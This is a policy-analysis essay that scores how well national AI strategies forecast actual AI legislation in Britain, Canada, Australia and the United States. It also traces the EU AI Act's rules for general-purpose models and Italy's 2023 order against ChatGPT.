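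Over the next two years the official wording weakened in small steps. In January 2025 the government agreed with a Commons committee that AI-specific legislation was necessary and said it would publish a consultation shortly, according to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) by SCL, a society for technology lawyers. In February the science minister, Lord Vallance, told the Lords that the government was still committed to legislation and was refining its proposals, according to Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament. He gave almost the same answer in an April debate (Hansard, 2025).

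By 17 November the government had dropped this commitment. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records it declining to "speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary Sessions" or to confirm the timing of any bill. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, used the same wording when asked for a timetable in January 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. This was a clear retreat for a government that had said "we remain committed" for more than a year, although one such answer means little by itself because ministers say this about all sorts of bills.

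Well before November, readers had reason to doubt that a bill was coming. PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025), an opinion article by the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney, quotes Kyle's promise in the summer of 2024 to launch a consultation "shortly". None had appeared when she wrote in September 2025. A consultation is much easier to publish than a bill, so by the spring of 2025 its absence was better evidence of whether a bill would follow than ministers' statements about their commitment.

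According to *Regulatory Outlook*, a newsletter from the law firm Osborne Clarke, the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 listed 37 bills, and none was an AI bill.

### What stopped the British bill

The government has given one explanation on the record. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Hansard, 2026), the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones called the pledge "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". Lord Harper, a Conservative, then asked the minister, Baroness Lloyd, why the policy had changed. She replied that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them, because AI is a general-purpose technology and regulators understand their own sectors.

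This is a reasonable argument against a law covering every use of AI, but Labour's manifesto pledge covered only a handful of companies and the models they build. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, pointed out in the debate that the risks of such models arise during development, before any sector regulator is involved. Baroness Lloyd's argument also can't explain a change of mind, because Conservative ministers had been making it since 2018 and Labour made its promise anyway.

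Several other explanations are in circulation, and the evidence for them varies.

**Pressure from Washington.** TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* repeats a Guardian report from early 2025, in which anonymous Labour sources said ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration. The timing fits, since US Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation at a Paris summit that February. Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) also links the delay to fear of diverging from American policy. Nobody has said so on the record. Peers in the June 2026 debate noted that President Trump had just ordered a system for vetting new frontier models, which should have made a British law less awkward, yet no bill followed that summer. American pressure probably contributed to the delay in 2025, but it does not explain the continued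 delay in 2026 well.

There is better evidence that the dispute over copyright delayed the AI bill. In late 2024 the government proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, and musicians, writers and publishers objected. The Lords then tried repeatedly to add a duty to disclose training data to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt with other matters, and ministers refused each time. By mid-2025 the planned AI bill had grown into a large bill that also covered copyright. Chambers' *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel* (2025) reported that the government had put it off until at least the next King's Speech. The Conservative government had also announced a copyright exception for AI training in June 2022, then dropped it in early 2023 after similar protests. The dispute doesn't explain why ministers never went ahead with the rules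 on powerful models alone.

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in September 2025, and the official wording changed within about ten weeks. The new team also had a different idea of what to legislate for. In the transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Narayan describes looking for gaps in the law harm by harm and filling each one. He gave the example of chatbots, some of which fell outside the Online Safety Act, so ministers sought powers in a policing bill to cover them. When Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked whether anyone had analysed the gaps across all sectors, he said he had not seen a single analysis of that kind. He also saw no reason to change the design of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests powerful models with their developers' voluntary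 cooperation. Kyle had wanted to write that cooperation into law. The change of minister is therefore a good explanation for why the promise vanished, but not for why the bill was already a year late.

Lack of parliamentary time is the weakest explanation. The session that began in July 2024 lasted nearly two years, and Parliament passed dozens of bills in it. Lack of time can hold up a finished bill, but this one was never finished.

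The evidence suggests that ministers never settled what the bill should contain. As the delay went on, new reasons for caution emerged, and responsibility for the bill eventually passed to people who had not promised it.

### Was "no statute for now" the better forecast?

The Conservative white paper has so far predicted British law correctly. Three and a half years after its publication, Britain had neither a general AI statute nor a law on developers of frontier AI. A reader who relied on Labour's manifesto instead would have been wrong.

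The white paper deserves only limited credit for this. "Initially" has no end date, so the forecast gets harder to refute the longer no law is passed. No more than about a tenth of governments with a strategy have a general AI statute, so a forecaster who had read nothing would also have guessed that no law would follow.

Labour's method has been very close to the Conservatives'. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that Labour ministers wrote to 19 regulators in January 2026 to ask how each would enable safe innovation with AI. The Conservatives had also promised a regulatory sandbox in 2023, and in May 2026 Labour announced a Regulating for Growth Bill that would allow sandboxes in any sector. Lord Clement-Jones feared that successful trials could lead to the permanent removal of legal protections. Labour had promised a bill to restrict AI developers but instead announced one that would loosen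 the rules for companies that use AI.

The manifesto's narrower promise, a ban on deepfakes, did become law. Conservative ministers had announced a similar offence in April 2024, but their bill lapsed when the election was called. Labour put the offence into the Data (Use and Access) Act, which Parliament passed in June 2025. The ban had wide support and no organised industry against it, and it could be added to a bill already in progress. The promised rules for frontier developers had none of these advantages. Both promises came from the same manifesto sentence, so counting that sentence as one promise would give a very misleading result.

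Pressure for a general law has continued. Lord Holmes, a Conservative whose own AI bill passed the Lords in 2024 and then lapsed at the election, argued in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) that the country could no longer accept "wait and see". On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, also called for a general law. Its report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), proposes a bill that would sort AI systems by risk, ban some uses, require approval in advance for the riskiest, and create a single AI oversight body able to punish companies. The committee found that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop a release.

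This bill would resemble the EU's AI Act much more than Labour's 2024 pledge. It is weak evidence that a law is coming, because committees can't make ministers legislate. In January 2025 the government accepted another committee's call for AI legislation but produced none. On 30 November Andy Burnham, who has since become prime minister, put an international agreement ahead of a British bill.

I would score the frontier pledge as dropped rather than pending. No minister has formally cancelled it, but there is no draft, consultation or entry in the legislative plan. China's AI law is in a stronger position because officials there still promise it.

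### Canada: a bill that ran out of parliament

Canada's 2017 strategy was about research. It funded institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto and the recruitment of leading scientists. It treated law only as a subject for academics to study and gave no sign that regulation would follow. In June 2022, the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27, which was mainly a rewrite of privacy law.

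Under AIDA, companies responsible for "high-impact" systems would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm and biased results, keep records, and tell the minister if serious harm was likely. The heaviest fines would have been 25 million Canadian dollars or 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The bill did not define "high-impact". The government planned to define it in regulations, which it did not expect to take effect before 2025.

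MPs and outside experts found it hard to judge a law whose scope was still unknown. Critics also objected that the industry minister would be responsible for both promoting AI companies and policing them. The government responded in November 2023, 17 months after introducing the bill, with long amendments that listed classes of high-impact systems and added duties for general-purpose models. The committee started voting on the bill clause by clause in the spring of 2024 but got stuck in the privacy sections and never reached AIDA. From late September, a dispute over government documents halted most business in the House of Commons.

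On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed the bills still before it, including AIDA. This is strong evidence that lack of time stopped AIDA, but it isn't the whole explanation. The Commons can revive a government bill in the next session by passing a motion, and the Liberals, who won the April 2025 election under Mark Carney, could have introduced AIDA again. That June, Evan Solomon, the country's first AI minister, said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and would not bring the old bill back whole. He also said that the United States and China did not want to accept constraints.

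The bill died when Parliament was prorogued, and a new minister from the same party decided not to revive it. Both facts are on the public record. Washington's influence is an inference, since Solomon's remark describes the competition Canada faces, not a demand from the Trump administration. Copyright played little part.

Canada's government published a new national strategy in June 2026. *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (Aldane, 2026) describes a ten-year plan to spread AI through the economy, with particular attention to technological sovereignty and public trust. Those themes are weak evidence of future law. Ministers had also presented Bill C-27 as a way to strengthen trust, but voluntary standards are just as compatible with that aim. A named bill with a date would be much stronger evidence, although AIDA failed despite having a full text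 and more than two years in Parliament.

### Australia: mandatory rules that became optional

Australia's AI Action Plan of 2021, from a conservative government, was mostly about skills and helping businesses adopt AI. The government began to consider regulation after Labor won the 2022 election and ChatGPT appeared. In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. Developers and users would have had to manage risks, test their systems, keep a human in control, tell people when AI was used, and let them challenge the results. The tenth guardrail would have required an assessment of whether a company had complied with the others.

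The Australian government asked the public how to make the guardrails binding. It could amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law that other laws would refer to, or pass a single AI act. On the same day it published a voluntary standard whose first nine guardrails were nearly the same as the proposed mandatory ones, so companies could see what the law was expected to require. A Senate committee recommended a dedicated AI act that November.

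Labor won again in May 2025 with a larger majority in the lower house, and Anthony Albanese remained prime minister. Australia is therefore the most useful of the three cases, because neither an election defeat nor a crowded timetable can explain what followed. But Husic lost his place in the cabinet in a contest between Labor factions, and Tim Ayres replaced him as industry minister. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing work on the guardrails until reviews had identified gaps in existing law. Husic, now a backbencher, publicly argued for an AI act.

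In its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, the Australian government dropped the proposed mandatory guardrails. It would instead rely on existing laws and regulators, and a new AI Safety Institute would monitor emerging risks.

The change of minister and the commission's advice are both well documented, and the plan closely follows the advice. It is harder to know which mattered more, because a government that wanted to drop the guardrails would have welcomed that advice. The case that American pressure was responsible is weak. Eight days after publishing the plan, the government began enforcing a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, despite objections from some of the largest American technology companies. Copyright wasn't the obstacle either, since in October the government had ruled out a copyright exception for AI training without tying the question to the guardrails.

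### The scorecard

The table lists the checkable legal measures that the three governments announced, with lead times in full months.

| Announcement | Outcome | Lead time | Verdict | What stopped it, and the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022: copyright exception for AI training | Government gave it up in early 2023 | None | Dropped | Protests from creative industries; strong |
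| Britain, November 2023: law on self-driving vehicles | Automated Vehicles Act, May 2024 | 6 | Arrived as announced | |
| Britain, April 2024: ban on making sexual deepfakes | Data (Use and Access) Act, June 2025 | 13 | Arrived as announced | |
| Britain, June 2024: binding rules for developers of the most powerful models | No bill or consultation | None | Dropped | Unsettled content and a new minister, moderate; Washington, weak to moderate |
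| Canada, June 2022: AIDA | Died in January 2025 | None | Dropped | Prorogation, then a new minister's decision; strong |
| Australia, September 2024: mandatory guardrails | Existing laws and voluntary guidance | None | Dropped | New minister and official economic advice; moderate to strong |

Two of the six measures (33 per cent) were delivered, both as announced. Australia's mandatory guardrails count as not delivered, because the voluntary version already existed on the day Husic proposed them and they were never given legal force. This is open to argument, and a generous scorer could count the guidance as delivery in another form, which would raise the rate to 50 per cent.

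The rate is low partly because this section covers countries chosen because promised bills failed there, so the difference between the rows is more useful than the total. Both measures that passed dealt with one product or one kind of abuse. All three attempts to put general duties on AI developers failed, one under a government with a large majority, one under a government without a majority, and one under a government that had just increased its majority.

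In all three countries, the minister who had announced the law was no longer in charge of it when the government abandoned it. None of these ministers lost the post because voters had removed their party from power. In Australia and Britain, forecasters could have taken warning from a cabinet reshuffle but not from election results.

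## The United States: strategies that change with the president

In Britain, Canada and Australia, the promise of an AI law did not outlast the tenure of the minister who made it. American presidents have seldom promised such laws, and since 2019 they have made AI policy mostly by executive order. The presidency has changed parties twice in that time, so scoring the US strategies requires checking how long each measure lasted as well as whether it was adopted.

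### Executive orders and statutes

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal departments and agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and any later president can cancel it with a signature. A statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. It remains law until Congress repeals it or it expires.

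A president can use an executive order to direct how agencies use their existing powers, but can't give them new ones. An order can therefore put a duty on a private company only where an existing statute allows it. An order also can't cancel a state law. When President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, the law firm ZwillGen explained in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) that those laws would stay enforceable unless a court or Congress acted.

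### What became of each federal strategy

In February 2019 Trump signed the order that launched the American AI Initiative, which most lists treat as the country's first national AI strategy. He told agencies to give AI priority in their research budgets, to share more data and computing power, and to train workers. He also gave the White House budget office 180 days to write guidance for agencies on regulating AI. The office published it in November 2020, about 15 months late. In it, the office told regulators to avoid rules that would needlessly hold back AI, and raised the possibility of using federal powers against inconsistent state laws. That idea later became central to federal AI policy.

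Congress put much of the initiative into a statute, the National AI Initiative Act, which it passed as part of the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021. The Act created a White House office to coordinate AI research and authorised several billion dollars of spending. It also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to write a framework for managing AI risks. The framework appeared in January 2023 and is voluntary. Biden's government ran these programmes although its opponents had started them, and the initiative is due to run until 2031.

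This is the best American example of a strategy leading to a statute, but the Act was easy to pass because both parties wanted the research money and it puts no duties on AI companies.

Biden's first strategy on the rights of people affected by AI was the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House science office published in October 2022. It set out five principles: safe systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination (unfair treatment caused by automated systems), data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The office said the principles were not binding, and it attached no bill or deadline to them, so the Blueprint contains nothing to score.

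The Blueprint was still a fair guide to the AI act that Colorado's legislature passed in May 2024. That act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, to notify people and to let them appeal to a human. It's hard to say how much of this came from the Blueprint, because the sponsors also worked from a Connecticut bill and the EU's AI Act contained similar ideas.

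Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed binding requirements on companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Companies had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results if they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was above outside estimates for any model then on the market. The requirement took effect in January 2024. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finished the rule.

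Trump cancelled the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted 448 days, and the reporting duty just under a year. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised the repeal, so predicting how long the reporting duty would last required reading that platform and the opinion polls.

The less conspicuous parts of Biden's AI policy lasted better under Trump. In April 2025 the budget office replaced its March 2024 rules for agencies' own use of AI, but the new memorandum still requires testing and human oversight where AI could seriously affect people. The government's AI Safety Institute, which tests powerful models, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept working. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists several evaluations of Chinese models that the renamed institute has published since.

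Trump's second strategy, America's AI Action Plan, came out on 23 July 2025. He signed three executive orders the same day, covering AI exports, ideological bias in AI that the government buys, and the building of data centres (HSToday, *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders to Boost Industry*). The plan has 103 recommendations, nearly all for federal agencies, and none is a proposal for a general AI statute. The Wilson Center found that most of the recommendations had made some progress by August 2026.

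The table gives the main binding measure that came out of each strategy, with durations in full months up to December 2026.

| Strategy | Main binding measure | In force | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Initiative, February 2019 | National AI Initiative Act | Since January 2021 | 71 months so far |
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, October 2022 | None | | |
| Executive order, October 2023 | Reports from developers of the largest models | January 2024 to January 2025 | 11 months |
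| Executive order, October 2023 | Rules on agencies' own use of AI | March 2024 to April 2025 | 12 months |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Three executive orders | Since July 2025 | 16 months so far |

The statute has lasted about six times as long as either of Biden's measures, but it mostly organises research. The only measure that imposed requirements on AI developers lasted 11 months. Some orders do outlast the president who issued them, as when Biden kept Trump's 2019 initiative, which Democrats also supported. A forecaster can reasonably expect an uncontroversial order to last and a disputed one to end when the other party next wins the White House.

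### The attempt to stop the states

The Constitution lets Congress override state laws on many subjects, which lawyers call pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted by a margin of one to pass Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. Senate rules limit bills of that type to budget matters, so senators rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Many state officials from both parties objected. A compromise for a five-year ban with exceptions then collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

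Opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, because some senators who wanted a ban gave up on this version once the compromise had failed. The vote was still a strong sign of what Congress would do next. Republican leaders tried to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again.

The Action Plan had come out three weeks after the Senate vote, and it was more cautious than the House had been. It recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules but leaving "prudent" state laws alone. Trump went further on 11 December 2025, after the second defeat in Congress, with Executive Order 14365. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the full text of the order, he gave his government these tasks:

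- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose part of their broadband money.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
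- Two White House advisers had to draft a bill overriding state AI laws that conflict with the order, but not otherwise lawful ones on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI.

The Justice Department created the task force on time, in January 2026. But three steps due on 11 March, including the Commerce Department's list and the FTC's statement, were still not done or not public on 24 April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

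The FTC later published a proposed policy statement, open for comment until 31 July. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the FTC would treat it as deceptive for a company to secretly change its system's answers to serve a goal other than the user's. It could then argue that a state law requiring such changes conflicts with federal law. The FTC named Colorado's act as an example, but Stateline, a news service that covers state governments, reported in July that Colorado's legislature had already repealed the relevant provision.

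The Institute for Law & AI expected the task force to argue that state laws interfere with trade between states and that existing federal regulations override them. The Supreme Court made the trade argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork from pigs raised in other states. The second argument requires a federal rule that conflicts with the state law, and the administration has few to offer because it prefers not to regulate AI. With its proposal, the FTC is trying to find one in a general ban on deceptive business practices.

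The Justice Department has supported at least two lawsuits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. One challenged Colorado's act. The other challenges a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement in that case in August. The December order's child safety exception doesn't prevent such support, since it limits only the bill that the advisers were to draft.

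### Colorado, California, New York and Illinois

Meanwhile, the states enacted 145 AI laws in 2025 alone, according to a Multistate.ai count reported by S&P Global, compared with the 25 federal laws that Stanford HAI counted over ten years. For 2026, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 1,539 bills introduced and 280 enacted (Niparko 2026, *The 2026 AI & Tech Policy Review*). The sources count differently, and many of these laws are narrow, but state lawmaking on AI is clearly increasing.

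Colorado is the one state where federal pressure may have worked, though its governor already had doubts about the 2024 act when he signed it. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026. The president had criticised it by name, and when xAI sued in April 2026, the Justice Department supported the suit. According to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026), the state repealed the act on 14 May, before it came into force, and replaced it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

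PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from regulating the technology to regulating its results. That is partly right, since the new law gives useful rights to people whom banks turn down. According to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026), banks must disclose their use of AI in such decisions, show customers the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes. But the legislature dropped the provision on algorithmic discrimination, which had been the act's main purpose, so for developers the change was a retreat from regulation.

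Washington probably sped up the repeal, but it wasn't the only cause, since Colorado's politicians had wanted to rewrite the act for two years. The new law isn't secure either. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was suspended because of the xAI case. The attorney general was still writing the detailed rules, and business groups were asking for more time to comply.

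California has the law that matters most to developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024, promised to keep working on the subject, and appointed a group of experts, who recommended transparency rules in June 2025. He signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025, less than ten weeks after the federal Action Plan. The act took effect on 1 January 2026.

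The California act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's cancelled order. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic danger. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

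New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, eight days after Trump's order, on condition that legislators amend it. The version they had passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul objected that it imposed duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the technology industry had also pressed for changes. Hochul signed the final text in March 2026.

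That text is close to California's but stricter in places. The deadline for reporting a serious incident is 72 hours, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also register with the state. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may learn little from them.

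New York kept regulating AI despite Trump's order. In a letter mentioned by S&P Global, two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, named the RAISE Act as a target and called the state a "de facto national regulator". The state still opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In late November Hochul signed a ban on toys with AI chatbots and told reporters that AI regulation would be a key topic of her next annual address, as Wilson (2026) reports in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*.

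| State law | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties | Earlier federal document with similar ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's replacement act (2026) | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027; lawsuit over its predecessor | Disclosure, access to data and correction when AI helps decide on loans and similar matters | Blueprint, 2022 |
| California's frontier act (2025) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Executive order, 2023 |
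| New York's RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration open | Registration, published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Executive order, 2023 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts in 2027 | Safety plans and incident reports | Executive order, 2023 |

Biden's two documents therefore described a good deal of what states later required. The states couldn't copy the order's legal basis, but they reused its computing threshold and its idea that developers should tell a government about safety. The order had companies report privately to the Commerce Department, and the states instead had them publish their plans. These ideas survived in state law after Trump cancelled the order in January 2025.

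### What the strategies foresaw

In nearly eight years, neither Trump nor Biden published a strategy proposing a general AI statute with duties for companies, and Congress has not passed one. The strategies were right as forecasts of federal law. Like Britain's white paper, they deserve only limited credit, because such laws are rare and Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law.

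The administration's latest statements also mostly oppose new binding rules for AI. In June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House order telling agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government certain powerful models before release. Under the order, the scheme does not authorize compulsory licensing. In September the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said of new AI laws "we don't need it" (Charles 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). In its March 2026 framework, the administration does ask Congress for a national standard, but chiefly to override some state laws.

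A company that relied on these documents alone to plan for its legal duties would have been badly misled. If it had put off work on a safety plan for its largest models after reading the Action Plan in July 2025, it would have had about five months to catch up before California's law took effect.

A president's strategy covers only the federal government, and the states never agreed to follow it. This is the main reason to read a strategy together with the constitution of the country that published it. The American plan for light regulation has failed because Congress has not passed the law that would stop the states from regulating AI themselves, whereas an EU member state's promise can fail because the EU legislates first.

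The plan itself also contained a clue, because a government has little reason to recommend withholding money from states with burdensome AI rules unless it expects states to pass some. A reader who took that recommendation as a sign of what states would do, and then looked up the bills in the California and New York legislatures, would have forecast the next 18 months fairly well.

State officials can resist pre-emption and still support a federal AI law. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive framework, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). Many of them would probably accept federal rules that required something of AI companies.

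### The scorecard

The table covers the checkable legal measures and enforcement steps that presidents announced in these documents. It leaves out preparatory steps such as the Commerce Department's list. Lead times and durations are in full months.

| Announcement | Outcome | Lead time | Verdict | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, February 2019: guidance to agencies on regulating AI | Budget office memorandum, November 2020 | 21 | Arrived as announced | Biden left it in place |
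| Biden, October 2023: reports from developers of the largest models | Duty began in January 2024 | 2 | Arrived as announced | 11 |
| Biden, October 2023: rules for agencies' own use of AI | Budget office memorandum, March 2024 | 4 | Arrived as announced | 12 |
| Trump, July 2025: federal funding to depend on states' AI rules | Instruction to agencies in Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | 4 | Arrived as announced | 11 so far |
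| Trump, December 2025: AI Litigation Task Force | Justice Department created it in January 2026 | 0 | Arrived as announced | 10 so far |
| Trump, December 2025: statute overriding state AI laws | Congress has not passed one | None yet | Still pending | |

Five of the six measures (83 per cent) were delivered as announced, a higher rate than in any other country scored so far, and the median lead time was only four months. The rate is high because the executive branch could deliver all five on its own authority. The sixth measure needs Congress and has not been delivered. The score for the fourth row is also generous, because it counts the instruction to agencies rather than any loss of money by a state. If a state had to lose a grant for the measure to count, it would be pending and the rate would fall to 67 per cent.

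Coverage looks much worse. Leaving aside narrower measures such as export controls, this record includes five sets of general duties on AI developers or users: Biden's reporting duty and the laws of Colorado, California, New York and Illinois. Federal strategies had announced only Biden's, so coverage is 20 per cent. Under the strict rule, which counts only nationwide measures as important, coverage would be 100 per cent, but the only measure left would be Biden's duty, which no longer exists. California's law formally applies in one state, but most of the leading American developers are based there and are unlikely to write a separate safety plan for everyone else.

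## AI laws and orders that no strategy announced

Coverage, the share of important adopted measures that an earlier strategy had announced, was low in the United States mainly because the states passed laws that no president had planned. But national governments have also adopted some of their most important AI measures since 2022 without first announcing them in a strategy.

### AI rules before and after ChatGPT

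OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A 2026 blog analysis tried to measure how much the pace of AI regulation changed afterwards. Its author compiled a list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025 by hand and compared it with attention to AI, measured by Google searches and by news coverage in a database of articles from around the world. The analysis also covered nuclear energy, another technology that governments regulate heavily.

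AI events on the list averaged 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's release and 1.00 a month after it. If the list covers every month of those eleven years, that is about 14 events in nearly eight years, then 37 in about three.

The author could not show that public attention caused the increase. News coverage of AI and searches for it rose and fell together. Higher search interest was followed by more positive coverage, but coverage did not predict searches. Once the author accounted for searches, the amount of coverage did not help predict new rules. Tests of whether attention predicted rules were inconclusive because attention, AI capabilities and lawmaking were all growing at once. The increase also came when news coverage was most favourable, which fits poorly with the idea that governments regulate AI mainly in response to scandals.

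The size of the increase is also uncertain, because one person decided what counted as an event and found only 14 from before ChatGPT. If that person missed ten earlier rules, the true increase would be about fourfold instead of nearly sevenfold. Old and obscure rules are the easiest to miss. Some of the later rules were also in progress before ChatGPT. China issued its deep synthesis rules five days before ChatGPT came out, and they took effect six weeks after its release.

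### How quickly governments acted

The author also counted the days from ChatGPT's release to official action in four places. The actions were of different kinds, so the last column of the table also shows the number of days until duties on companies began.

| Government | Official action | Days in the analysis | Legal power | Days until duties began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Order against ChatGPT | 120 | EU data protection law | 120 |
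| China | Rules on generative AI | About 170 for the draft, 258 for the rules | Existing system of internet and algorithm rules | 258 |
| United States | Biden's executive order | 334 | Defense Production Act of 1950 | 424 |
| EU | Political agreement on the AI Act | 373 | None; it needed a new law | 976 |

One of these figures looks wrong. China's internet regulator published its draft on 11 April 2023, which was 132 days after ChatGPT's release.

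The author argues that governments act fastest when they can use existing powers. Italy's regulator applied a privacy law and Biden used a defence statute, while the EU had to finish a bill. The last column supports this explanation better than the author's own figures do, because the order of the four stays the same and the EU falls much further behind.

But a forecaster can't tell from an existing power whether a government will use it. Data protection authorities in the other 26 EU countries could have applied the same law to ChatGPT, and none of them suspended the service. Existing powers do explain how soon a government can act once it has decided to.

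The author's wider estimates of regulatory delay are less reliable. They cover six AI milestones, including driverless cars and systems that predict protein structures, and give China a median of 10.2 months from a new capability to a binding rule. Another calculation in the same analysis gives China 31 months. The author also counts the same Chinese rules twice, as a response to ChatGPT after 8.5 months and as a response to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, after five months.

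### The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. A general-purpose model has no single use, so its developer could not easily tell which duties applied.

National governments noticed this gap a year before ChatGPT's release. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was then chairing the Council's negotiations, proposed an article on general-purpose systems, mainly to keep them outside the law unless somebody put them to a regulated use. France, which chaired next, proposed duties for them in 2022. The Council adopted its position on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT came out, and left the details of those duties to the Commission. Parliament added its own rules for such models in June 2023.

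The final chapter requires developers to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations are presumed to pose "systemic risk", and their developers must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The duties began on 2 August 2025.

ChatGPT therefore made the chapter much stricter and more prominent, but negotiators were already discussing the subject. The Council's drafts would have given a company about a year's warning before ChatGPT's release, much more than it would have got from reading only strategies.

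The best argument that earlier documents covered the chapter rests on two passages in the 2020 white paper. The Commission wanted any definition of AI to be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. It also thought each duty should fall on whoever was best placed to address the risk, and gave developers as the example for risks that arise during development. These passages gave fair reason to expect some duties on companies that build models. The 2026 analysis goes further and credits the 2021 proposal with recognising systems like ChatGPT 19 months before ChatGPT's release, because the proposal's definition of AI was wide enough to include them.

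This goes too far, because a company learns little from a definition that covers its product if the rest of the law contains no duties designed for that product. The white paper predicted a law and, loosely, the idea of sharing duties among companies, but it did not predict the chapter itself.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train ChatGPT. It also objected that OpenAI did not properly inform people, that ChatGPT gave false information about them, and that OpenAI did not check the ages of children using it. A leak ten days earlier had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details.

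OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in response to a temporary order that applied only to that company. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding clearer privacy notices, an age check, and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. For four weeks, the order was the strictest measure against a chatbot in any Western country.

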